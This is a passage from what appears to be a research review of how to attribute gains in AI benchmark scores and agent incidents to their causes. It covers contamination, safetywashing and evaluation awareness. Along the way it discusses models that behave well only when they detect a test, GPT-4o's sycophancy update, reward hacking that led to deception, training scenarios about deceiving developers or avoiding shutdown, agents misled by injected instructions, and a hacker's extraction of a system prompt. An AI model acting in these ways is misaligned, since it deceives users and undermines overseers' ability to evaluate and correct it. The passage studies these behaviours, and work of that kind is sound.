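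*BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews how test material can reach a model. Developers may train on the test items themselves, on paraphrases that a search for matching text will miss, or on data sets derived from a benchmark. Repeatedly checking scores on the same hidden test can also leak information, even if no test item enters the training data.

Developers can search for overlap between training and test data by meaning as well as by text. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Such a check can rule out most reuse of test items, but not an advantage from practice, because tasks that teach a model to work in a terminal also prepare it for a benchmark of terminal work.

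ARC Prize keeps most of its games private, but it must send the Semi-Private games to the companies whose models it tests. In its testing policy, ARC Prize acknowledges that some of these games may leak despite agreements not to retain them. It therefore monitors the gap between public and Semi-Private scores, since a narrowing gap can mean that the Semi-Private games have become too familiar. This check stops being informative when models approach 100% on both sets, because the gap then closes whether or not games have leaked.

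ARC Prize expects higher scores on ARC-AGI-3's Semi-Private games than on its public games because the public ones are harder. In the official harness, Sol instead scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the Semi-Private ones. Exposure to the public games might explain this, but the 5.5-point gap is weak evidence of it, since ARC Prize accepts gaps of up to 15 points when it verifies outside submissions.

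People can also put knowledge of the test into the harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Agno's *ARC-AGI Arcade* reports the software company's test of its own product on the public games. A small Gemini model scored 37.33 without help and 96.42 with notes that another model had written after playing. The small model's parameters hadn't changed, so the 59-point gain came from the notes.

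These results make it harder to interpret NVIDIA's (2026) claim that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The gain could come from a more general way of managing long tasks or from engineers adapting the system to these games. Running AVO unchanged on games written after its engineers had finished it would help separate these two explanations.

### The runs needed to show that a model improved

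The smallest useful comparison runs the old and new models once each in the same harness, with the same budget, on tasks that neither has seen. It can show that the new model is better under those conditions. Astra's lead over Sol in the Standard harness, 62.7% to 7.8%, is evidence of this kind, and the 55-point gap is too large to attribute to ordinary variation between runs.

To claim that the improvement doesn't depend on one harness, a tester has to run each model in a neutral harness and in the one its developer recommends, which makes four configurations. If the new model does better in both, it has improved regardless of whether the model or the harness is changed first. If it does better in only one, the tester has to name that harness in the claim. To make a claim about different budgets, the tester also has to run each of the four configurations at a low and a high budget, which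 makes eight.

Each configuration should be run several times, because ARC Prize's scores come from single runs. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% with low effort and 35.2% with none, and one run of each isn't enough to tell whether that difference is real or noise. Three runs of all four configurations would cost about $260,000, assuming each run costs as much as Astra's max-effort runs and the older model costs the same to test. ARC Prize's policy limits each run to $10,000, and every Astra run exceeded that.

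Testing on new tasks controls for contamination but not for practice on similar tasks. A developer with access to both models could give them the same additional training on the task before testing them. If the new model's lead disappears, it was probably due to practice, and if the lead remains, practice is a less likely explanation.

Even then, the result applies only to what the benchmark measures. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 at launch, the same as the model it replaced, on the Intelligence Index, a collection of tests run by the company Artificial Analysis. For ARC-AGI-3, the most useful missing result is Sol's score on the Semi-Private games in the Provider Adapter harness at max effort.

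## Tracing a safety-relevant behaviour to training factors

When a new model scores better on a safety benchmark, developers often credit their safety training. But the model may simply be more capable and understand the questions better, or it may recognize more often that it is being tested. Developers also tend to change several parts of the training at once, so even a real improvement in safety is hard to trace to one of them.

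### Safety scores that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, proposed a way to check whether a safety benchmark measures anything besides general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's 12 scores into one capability score, the weighted sum on which the models differ most (the first principal component). This score accounts for 71% of the variance across the 12 benchmarks. Finally, they correlated the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

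| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite prompts designed to prevent refusal | −0.31 |
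| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help someone make a weapon | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting a capability gain as a safety gain.

The correlation between calibration and accuracy can depend on the scoring formula. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. On the same benchmark, the correlation with accuracy was 0.20 for one measure of calibration error and 0.96 for the Brier score. The Brier score's correlation was higher because it also rewards a model for getting more answers right.

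If the analyst counts capability first, it accounts for 66% of the variance in the models' TruthfulQA ranks (0.81 squared), which leaves 34% for everything else, including safety training. But this remainder depends on the order in which the analyst counts the predictors. For example, a safety score might correlate 0.8 with capability and 0.6 with the amount of safety training, while the two predictors correlate 0.6 with each other because the richest developers spend the most on both.

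| Order of counting | Credit to capability | Credit to safety training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, then safety training | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| Safety training, then capability | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.66 |

Safety training seems to account for almost none of the explained variance in the first order and more than half in the second. In either order, among equally capable models, one standard deviation more safety training goes with a score 0.19 standard deviations higher.

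### Capability as a cause of safety

Counting capability first suits Ren and colleagues' question of how much safety research adds to what larger models would have achieved anyway. The part credited to capability may still be real safety. For example, a model that follows instructions more accurately may also follow its safety instructions more accurately. Ren and colleagues accept that if a benchmark measures a real safety property and correlates strongly with capability, the property will probably improve as models do. They conclude that, in that case, safety researchers should work on problems that larger models won't solve.

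A high correlation between capability and safety scores has at least three possible explanations. Capability may make models safer, the safety benchmark may measure knowledge rather than safety, or well-funded developers may produce models that are both more capable and better trained for safety. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests computer-use agents on long tasks, finds that agents that follow instructions better also tend to act more safely. It suggests instruction following, safety tuning and reasoning as likely reasons. Safety tuning is a separate cause that accompanies capability, so the correlation can't show how much safety a developer would gain from capability alone.

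Safety training can also raise a model's capability score, for example by teaching it to follow instructions. Capability is then partly a mediator of the training's effect on behaviour, so counting capability first attributes some of that effect to capability instead of to the training.

The scoring can make weak models look safe. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each task it completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets a better safety score than one that succeeds. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 18 models on AgentHarm and two other safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest at difficult science questions, had the best AgentHarm score. *LPS-Bench* excludes runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, which removes this advantage but also means that models are scored on different sets of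 runs.

### Recent evidence on capability and safety

Wang and colleagues measured capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA, and compared it with three kinds of behaviour. They started with about 20 models from 2024 and 2025, then added more for the two safety measures.

| Behaviour | Correlation with capability, original models | Correlation with capability, larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer-service tasks | +0.60 | – |
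| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Refusing harmful requests under jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 |

More capable models were clearly better at the tasks, but not consistently safer. The two safety correlations changed a lot when the set of models grew, although the confidence intervals for both changes include zero. Smaller samples were even less reliable. In the first seven models, those with higher AgentHarm scores tended to be worse at recognizing harmless behaviour on another benchmark, R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of 0.5 or stronger, positive or negative.

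R-Judge tests how well a model labels records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Its usual score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model identifies with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. F1 has a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU scores, but the share of safe records labelled correctly has a correlation of only 0.16. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get an F1 of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested. F1 therefore partly reflects a model's tendency to answer "unsafe", and so does any attempt to divide F1 between capability and safety training.

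Developers differed even after Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability. Among companies with at least three models in the larger set, the developer accounted for roughly 34% of the remaining variation in the blackmail ranks and 57% in the jailbreak ranks. Capability alone accounts for only about 3% and 12% of the variance in these rankings, so its overlap with developer is small, and counting developers first would not raise their share by much. This result therefore depends less than most on the order in which the factors are counted. It doesn't identify what the developers did differently, and Wang and colleagues warn that tests of knowledge may not measure the abilities that matter for agents.

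Comparing models from the same company controls for some differences between developers. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to particular people's lives, scores models on both capability and avoiding harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. Two newer or larger Gemini models scored about 0.6 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on capability but at most 0.11 higher on avoiding harm. These are only three comparisons, but they suggest that the usual changes from one model to the next do little to improve this kind of safety.

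*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models take dangerous actions in areas such as cybersecurity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models' general quality. The paper describes capability as largely decoupled from safety. Capability could still affect safety, because opposing effects can cancel, as in the schools example by Cain and Watts. A capable model may understand safety rules better and also be better at finding ways to break them.

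### Models that recognize a test

Training can also improve a safety score by making a model better at recognizing tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the improvement won't carry over to ordinary use.

Suppose a developer trains a model not to hide its actions from users, and tests it on the same scenarios before and after. The model recognizes 20% of the scenarios as tests before training and 80% afterwards.

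| | Hides its actions when it recognizes a test | Hides its actions when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9% | 10% |
| After training | 1% | 8% |

The overall rate falls from 9.8% to 2.4%, a drop of 7.4 points. If the analyst changes awareness first, using the old rates of hiding, awareness accounts for 0.6 points, or 8% of the drop. If the analyst changes it last, using the new rates, it accounts for 4.2 points, or 57%. The 3.6-point difference, about half of the drop, requires both a model that recognizes the test and training that makes it behave differently when it does.

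A company about to release the model doesn't need to settle these shares. If users' requests never look like tests to the model, the rate in ordinary use falls from 10% to 8%. This 2-point drop is much smaller than the drop in the test, and neither order of counting gives it directly.

The calculation assumes that awareness causes the difference between the columns. In a real test, the scenarios a model recognizes may also differ in other ways. For example, an unrealistic scenario might be easier to recognize and also offer less reason to hide anything. To measure the effect of awareness, researchers must vary the model's awareness while keeping the scenario the same.

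Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tried this with open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They gave each model pairs of prompts that differed in whether it was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator, and recorded the average difference in its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. This difference gave them a direction in the model's activations that represents being tested. They used it in two ways:

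- As a probe, it separated ordinary user prompts from benchmark prompts better than chance in all six models, at least at the best layer of each.
- As a means of steering, they added it to the activations of four of the models while those models were writing. Another model then scored the answers from 0 to 3 for signs of evaluation awareness. Steering towards being tested raised the average by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

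Without steering, the models rarely mentioned being tested, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers received a score of 0. The probe also poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation between the two measures was below 0.19 in every model and mostly no better than for a random direction. Dividing a safety improvement between training and awareness may therefore give different results depending on whether awareness is measured by what the model writes or by what the probe detects.

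The steering experiment shows that the direction can influence what a model writes about being tested, but not how much awareness changes a model's honesty, because its outcome was the awareness score. To find that out, a researcher would have to measure the rate of dishonest answers with the model steered towards and away from awareness of being tested, both before and after safety training. Those four rates would fill in the table above, provided that steering changes nothing else. Strong steering doesn't meet that condition, because it made some models produce empty or garbled answers.

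Awareness of being tested also changes during training. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Heidari and colleagues found some sign of awareness in 0.9% of answers before post-training and in 6.1% of answers from the version trained to reason. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the figure rose from 0.5% to 3.2%. A difference in safety scores between these versions would include any effect of the change in awareness. Heidari and colleagues also cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned that it was being tested.

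Researchers can make models less aware of being tested by making tests more realistic, but only to a degree. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes awareness caused by the test environment from awareness caused by the task. Researchers can fix an artificial environment, but some dangerous behaviour is possible only in high-stakes tasks that companies probably don't yet give to models. A model given such a task could reasonably suspect it was being tested, however well researchers built the test.

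More tests of the same kind can't show why a model behaves differently when it notices signs of a test. It may have overfitted to the style of test prompts, or it may be pursuing a different aim when it thinks nobody is checking. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that these two explanations can't be told apart by the model's behaviour within the tests.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

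An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025, changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation) late on Sunday, and began restoring the previous model on Monday.

OpenAI first explained the model's sycophancy by saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted on 30 April. Two days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) listed more possible causes. The model update had combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, "among others". One change was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially thought that each change had looked beneficial individually but "may have played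 a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". It believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's description of its tests doesn't establish that the changes interacted. OpenAI says it often tests minor adjustments separately, then combines them and evaluates the resulting model, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. A change could therefore have looked beneficial on its own while making the model somewhat more sycophantic.

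Suppose 5% of the old model's answers were sycophantic and three changes each added 4 percentage points. With all three, the rate would be 17%. If users start to complain at 15%, no single change would cause complaints, and removing any one of the three would prevent them. The effects on the rate add up, so the changes interact only when the outcome measured is whether users complain. Alternatively, each change might have had no effect alone, and the 12-point increase might have required all three. OpenAI's account is consistent with both cases.

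The evidence on individual changes is also limited. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and so probably amplified the problem. It had seen stored information about a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. It reports no sycophancy rates for the old model, the new model or versions with only some of the changes.

Restoring the old model removed all the changes at once. If sycophancy then returned to its earlier level, something in the update must have been responsible, but the rollback can't show which change or how much each contributed. OpenAI had also changed the system prompt the night before the rollback, and says this reduced much of the harm. That is evidence that the prompt affects sycophancy, but not that the earlier prompt caused it.

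Fortune (2025) reports a rival explanation from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who claimed to have extracted the system prompt during the update and again after the rollback. He identified differences in wording that could have caused the behaviour. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt to reduce sycophancy, so the two versions would differ even if the earlier wording had played no part. A comparison of the prompts used before and during the update would have been more informative.

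To divide the increase in sycophancy among feedback, memory and recent data, OpenAI would need to train a model with each of the eight combinations of the three changes and run the same test on all of them. Testing each model with the old and new system prompts would make 16 configurations. OpenAI could probably do most of this privately, since it has the old model, the data and the reward signals. It said after the rollback that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, which would at least let it measure each change's effect before combining them.

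### Misalignment from reward hacking

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by deliberately changing one training factor. One candidate cause is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how the developer calculates it, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. A model that learns to cheat this way might also start to misbehave in other situations.

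An appendix to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tests this with two OpenAI models. One experiment compares a version of o3-mini that had learned to hack its reward with one that had not. The other fine-tunes GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking and compares it with a baseline that doesn't hack.

All the models scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment, which had revealed broad misbehaviour in models trained on insecure code or wrong advice. The researchers suspected subtler effects and ran three tests of deception. They concluded that reward hacking causes some misaligned behaviour.

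The size of the effect therefore depends on which outcome is measured. Someone who looked only at the main test would not blame reward hacking at all, because that test showed no misbehaviour. The deception tests came after that result, so a new experiment that specified them in advance would provide stronger evidence. The GPT-4o experiment measures the effect of learning from examples of hacking, which may differ from the effect of discovering hacks during reinforcement learning.

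These comparisons test a single change, so they can't show whether reward hacking interacts with other parts of training. Safety training before or after the hacking might prevent deception, or might only prevent the behaviour that the main test detects. Finding out would require training models with both reward hacking and safety training, with only one of them, and with neither.

### Pretraining on text about AI

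Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did combine different training stages. They asked whether models learn to misbehave from the many descriptions of misbehaving AI on the internet. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. Some models also received synthetic documents, about 1% of the training data, in which an AI in a high-stakes situation chose either a good or a bad action. All the models then went through the same post-training, first fine-tuning on example conversations and then training on preferred answers.

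The test gave each model a situation and two options, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding a shutdown. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option on questions related to the synthetic documents. "At the end" means the documents appeared only in an extra stage of one billion tokens before post-training.

| Documents added | Before post-training | After post-training |
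|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Misaligned AI, at the end | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Aligned AI, at the end | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Spreading stories of misaligned AI throughout pretraining raised the misalignment rate by 6.1 points before post-training, but after post-training the same model was 8.0 points below the baseline. The stories therefore appear harmful if an analyst measures their effect before post-training and beneficial if the analyst measures it afterwards, and this reversal would appear on any scale.

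Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. The lower rate after post-training appears with all four system prompts they tried and on a separate set of questions for which they had generated no documents. The increase before post-training is less well supported, because the two models had almost the same rate, about 40%, on the separate questions.

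Either result could reflect differences between individual training runs. Tice and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, and their error bars cover changes in question wording, not repeated training. The baseline also came from an existing pretrained model, while the model trained on misaligned documents throughout came from a separate run. That model's misalignment rate fell sharply early in the last part of pretraining, even though the proportion of misaligned documents stayed the same, and the researchers could not explain why.

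The models that received documents only at the end allow a cleaner comparison because they started from the same pretrained model as the baseline. In these models, the misaligned documents raised the rate both before post-training, by 28.8 points, and after it, by 10.8 points. The reversal may therefore depend on exposing the model to these documents early in training, or it may be specific to one run.

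The benefit of documents about aligned AI is much larger and easier to trust. The documents lowered the rate at both stages and in every version that Tice and colleagues trained. Greater capability can't explain this, because these models averaged 2 to 4 points below the baseline on general benchmarks. Memorized answers can't fully explain it either, because including the documents throughout pretraining also cut the rate on the separate questions from 40% to 6%, measured before post-training.

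However, the documents closely resembled the test scenarios. Fictional stories about well-behaved AI had much less effect, and Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the resemblance may be the main reason. Choosing the better of two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task, so the result may not apply to agents.

They also filtered most discussion of AI out of the training data. Combined with the documents about aligned AI, this filtering lowered the rate from 44.7% to 4.2% before post-training and from 34.9% to 15.6% afterwards. The table breaks down these reductions for documents added throughout pretraining.

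| | Filtering's contribution if counted first | Filtering's contribution if counted last | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 13.8 points | 5.0 points | 40.5 points |
| After post-training | 4.1 points | −2.4 points | 19.3 points |

The documents account for most of the reduction in both orders and at both stages. Before post-training, filtering's share is 34% if it is counted first and 12% if it is counted last. On a logarithmic scale the shares are 16% and 33%, so filtering's share is larger when it is counted last. Filtering's negative contribution after post-training is too small to take seriously. With a system prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, filtering lowered the rate by 2.0 points when counted last.

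### Whether an effect lasts through later training

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, post-training reduced the effect of the aligned documents but did not eliminate it. Documents spread throughout pretraining lowered the misalignment rate by 35.5 points before post-training and 21.7 points afterwards, so about 60% of the effect remained. For documents added at the end, the reduction fell from 43.8 points to 19.7, so 45% remained. A developer who tested only before post-training would therefore prefer to add the documents at the end, even though adding them throughout was slightly better after post-training.

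These percentages come from one post-training recipe. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking by the model itself. Examples aimed at those behaviours might have brought the baseline down to the level of the other models, in which case the pretraining documents would have had little further effect. Tice and colleagues also left out the reinforcement learning that companies now use to train models to reason, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the effect would remain in a commercial model.

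Their study also shows that a protective effect can survive one kind of later training but not another. The benefit of pretraining on documents about aligned AI survived further training on harmless material, but this pretraining did not prevent the broad misalignment that sometimes follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

A better test would train models with and without the pretraining documents, using several seeds for each, and apply at least two post-training recipes to every model, one of them aimed at deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one model costs about $35,000, including post-training. Three seeds with the documents and three without would therefore cost about $210,000, plus the cost of applying the second post-training recipe to each model.

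## Assigning an incident to its causes

Investigators usually decide whether a fault caused an incident by asking whether the incident would have happened without it. This test works well for a single fault, but when there are several, it can make each of them look fully responsible, or none of them.

### Both faults needed, or either one enough

Suppose an agent emails a customer's records to a stranger because it read a misleading instruction and had permission to send files outside the company. Removing either fault would have prevented the leak, so each looks fully responsible. Now suppose the agent had the same permission but read two misleading instructions, either of which would have been enough. Removing only one would not have prevented the leak, so neither instruction looks responsible, even though the leak required at least one of them.

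The Shapley value gives each fault half the credit in both cases. When either fault is enough to cause the leak, the one counted first adds everything and the one counted second adds nothing. When both are needed, the order is reversed. The equal shares don't reflect that the company can prevent the leak by fixing one fault in the first example but has to fix both in the second.

Philosophers and computer scientists have developed definitions of causation for single events that handle redundant faults better. Joseph Halpern sets out the best-known family in *Actual Causality* (2016). Roughly, a fault can be a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some permitted change to the other circumstances. Without the second misleading instruction, the leak would depend on the first, so the first counts as a cause.

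In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Hana Chockler and Halpern turn this idea into a degree of responsibility, 1 / (k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the fault. In their example of an election won 11–0, each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch sides before one vote could decide the result.

| | Both faults needed | Either fault enough |
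|---|---|---|
| Removing one fault prevents the leak | Yes | No |
| Faults the company has to fix | One | Two |
| Shapley share of each fault | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Degree of responsibility of each fault | 1 | 1/2 |

Degrees of responsibility measure how close each factor came to being decisive. They are not shares, so they don't have to add up to 1. The 11 voters' degrees, for example, add up to almost 2.

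The timing of events can also matter. Suppose one agent deletes a file at noon, and another agent with the same bad instruction tries to delete it five minutes later and finds it gone. Either agent alone would have deleted the file, so a comparison of outcomes treats them alike, and the Shapley value gives each half the blame. Halpern's approach picks out only the first agent, because it lets us hold fixed the fact that the second agent deleted nothing. An investigator needs the log to tell which agent deleted the file, since experiments on the final outcome can't show this.

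### Faults that raise a risk

Most faults make an incident more likely without making it certain. Suppose the risk of a leak is 1% with neither of two faults, 3% with only fault A, 4% with only fault B and 12% with both. In a system with both faults, removing A lowers the risk from 12% to 4%, so A's attributable fraction is 67%. Removing B instead lowers it to 3%, so B's is 75%, and the two fractions add up to 142%.

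The epidemiologists Geir Egil Eide and Olaf Gefeller addressed this problem in *Sequential and average attributable fractions as aids in the selection of preventive strategies* (1995). Their sequential fractions come from applying sequential attribution to a risk, and their average fractions are the corresponding Shapley values. Ferguson and colleagues later developed methods for estimating average fractions with confidence intervals.

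| Order of removal | Fault A | Fault B | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 8 points (67%) | 3 points (25%) | 1 point (8%) |
| B, then A | 2 points (17%) | 9 points (75%) | 1 point (8%) |
| Average | 5 points (42%) | 6 points (50%) | 1 point (8%) |

A company that has decided to fix A and then B can use the first row directly, because it gives the reduction in risk at each stage. The company can't use B's average of 6 points this way, because fixing B lowers the risk by either 9 points or 3, depending on whether the company has already fixed A.

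We can also use the same risks to estimate how many incidents needed both faults. Among 100 systems with both faults, there would be about 12 incidents. If neither fault ever prevents an incident, one of the 12 would have happened without either fault, A alone would have been enough for two others, and B alone for three others. If those two and three are all different incidents, the remaining six needed both faults. If the two are among the three, eight needed both. So between half and two thirds of the incidents needed both faults. We can't tell from the risks which of these groups a particular incident belongs to, but we might be able to tell from its record.

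### Choosing one step in an agent's record

An agent's record lists its messages and actions step by step, and developers want to know which step to fix. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If a record contains several, the benchmark treats the earliest as the correct answer.

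Suppose one agent looks up last year's prices at step 3, and another skips a required check at step 9 that would have caught the mistake. Correcting either step would have saved the task, but by convention only the earliest such step, step 3, counts as the cause. This convention doesn't help a developer who can improve the checking agent but not the one that looks up prices.

The convention can also favour the earliest step when several mistakes would each have caused the failure alone. In the formal definition, the steps after the corrected one are adjusted "to ensure correctness". If this includes correcting later, unrelated mistakes, then correcting the earliest mistake always makes the task succeed, while correcting a later one leaves the earlier one in place, so the task still fails.

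For failures that no single correction would prevent, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead selects the step whose correction reduces the failure most. If faults A and B in the earlier example were steps in a record, this rule would select B even if A came first, because correcting B leaves a risk of 3%, while correcting A leaves 4%. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) selects the latest step at which a fresh decision by the agent could still have saved the task. Three investigators could therefore agree on everything that happened and still name three different steps.

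Experts disagree even when they don't have to choose a single step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to work through 289 records independently and mark every step that contributed to the failure. The annotation took about 346 hours of expert time. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. In one of the paper's examples, the experts disagree because one expects the agent to search the web first and another thinks it can reasonably start by writing code.

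In and colleagues conclude that a failure can have several valid attributions. That is plausible, but some of the experts' disagreement could come from oversights or from different thresholds for calling a step a failure. Asking the experts to mark the same records again some weeks later would show how often they disagree with themselves. The Who&When experts marked 15 to 30% of their initial answers as uncertain, then reached a single answer for each record by discussing their disagreements.

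Language models have become much better at matching the experts' answers. The best method in the original Who&When study identified the right step in only 14.2% of cases, a figure that Shah still cites as the state of the art. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reports 55.2% on records from automatically designed systems and 29.3% on longer records from a hand-built one. In and colleagues attribute the earlier poor results to the assumption of a single right answer. The newer methods do far better under the same assumption, so the limitations of the older models and methods must also have contributed.

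Bakish and colleagues' results also contain an unusually strong interaction. They gave models either the raw record or a version that grouped consecutive steps by the same agent.

| | Raw record | Grouped record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 20.6% | 48.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 46.4% | 48.8% |

Replacing Sonnet 4 with Opus 5 accounts for 91% of the 28-point gain if the model changes first, and 1% if the format changes first. With only about 125 records, each score could be off by several points, but that wouldn't explain such a large difference. Sonnet 4 seems to depend on the grouping much more than Opus 5 does.

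The benchmark's answers are experts' judgements about what would have happened if a step had been corrected, so even perfect agreement with them wouldn't prove that the chosen step caused the failure. Testing those judgements requires rerunning the agents with the step corrected.

### Replaying the agent's decisions

Shah's program, also called Causal Agent Replay, restores an agent to its exact situation at a given step, has the same model make the decision again, and lets the run continue. Because language models often answer the same prompt differently, the program repeats this many times and measures how often the task still fails.

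Redrawing the agent's decision at one step also leads to new decisions at every later step. Redrawing an irrelevant early step can therefore seem to prevent the failure when a better decision later on prevented it, so Shah selects the latest step with a clear effect.

For failures that need several mistakes, the program estimates Shapley values. It keeps some of the original decisions, redraws the rest, and averages each decision's effect over many random orders. Shah tested this on an artificial three-step process that fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. The published total implies that a redrawn step goes wrong 30% of the time.

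| Original mistakes kept | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| One | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

Each mistake adds 0.21 to the probability of failure if counted first and 0.70 if counted second, so its Shapley value is the average of these, about 0.455. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about 0 for the irrelevant third step. Testing each mistake while keeping the other would have given 0.70 for each, or 1.40 in total, although the two together add only 0.91.

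This shows that the program calculates the intended quantity when the process is simple and known. Shah doesn't report a similar test on real failures of language-model agents. The method is also harder to use with real tools, since an investigator can't send a payment again just to see what the agent does next. Shah limits it to simulated tools. Companies that host models also can't guarantee the same output for the same input.

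The number of replays grows quickly too. For a ten-step run, averaging over 100 random orders with 20 replays per combination would take about 22,000 replays. Shah lets the user set a budget, but fewer replays make the estimates less precise.

Redrawing a decision can also miss a mistake that the agent always makes. If an agent trusts every email it reads, redrawing its decision to trust a particular one changes nothing, so none of the failure is attributed to that decision. Redrawing shows how much the failure depended on chance variation in the agent's behaviour. Replacing the decision with a correct one would show whether better behaviour would have prevented the failure.

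### Faults outside the agent

An agent can also fail because it received bad information. Shah's program can replace a tool's result, but it computes attribution scores only by resampling the agent's decisions. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) tests what happens when an analysis leaves out faults in the surrounding systems. It simulates agents that handle customers' payment problems while messages between the payment systems arrive late, twice, out of order or not at all.

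Sharma created 545 cases with a known cause. In some, the agent was at fault. In others, the loss came from one faulty message, from two that were both needed, or from two that were each enough. The table shows how often four methods identified the right cause and how many replays each used per case.

| Method | One faulty message | Two, both needed | Two, either enough | Agent at fault | Replays |
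|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the agent's decisions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 70.5 |
| Repair one message at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 8.4 |
| Find the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 280.1 |

The zeros in the first row follow from the method's design, as Sharma points out, because it cannot identify a faulty message as a cause. As a result, in the experiment the method attributed to the agent $114,383 of losses that faulty messages had caused, and acting on its results would have recovered none of that money.

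Finding the smallest set of repairs took over 100 times less computation than calculating Shapley values, and it is enough for a company that only wants to prevent the loss. But Sharma's agents were fixed programs that behave identically in every replay. With a language model, each repair would have to be tested over many replays, which would show only how much it changed the probability of the loss.

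In one case, a simulated agent lost $28.00 because of two faulty messages, and repairing either would have prevented the loss. The Shapley value assigns $14.00 to each message. Analysing only the agent's decisions would instead assign all $28.00 to its failure to ship the goods at the start. Shipping then would have avoided the loss, but the agent had no evidence yet that the customer had paid.

Sharma also divides each agent's losses among the infrastructure, the agent's policy (its rules for choosing actions) and a remainder that even the best available agent would lose. The parts always add up to the total, and Sharma calls the division exact. But the attribution is sequential, because Sharma first repairs the messages with the original agent in place and then replaces that agent with the best available one.

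The published averages let us reverse the order, because the best agent loses $31.37 per case with or without the faulty messages. For a simple rule-based agent that loses $213.63, the results are:

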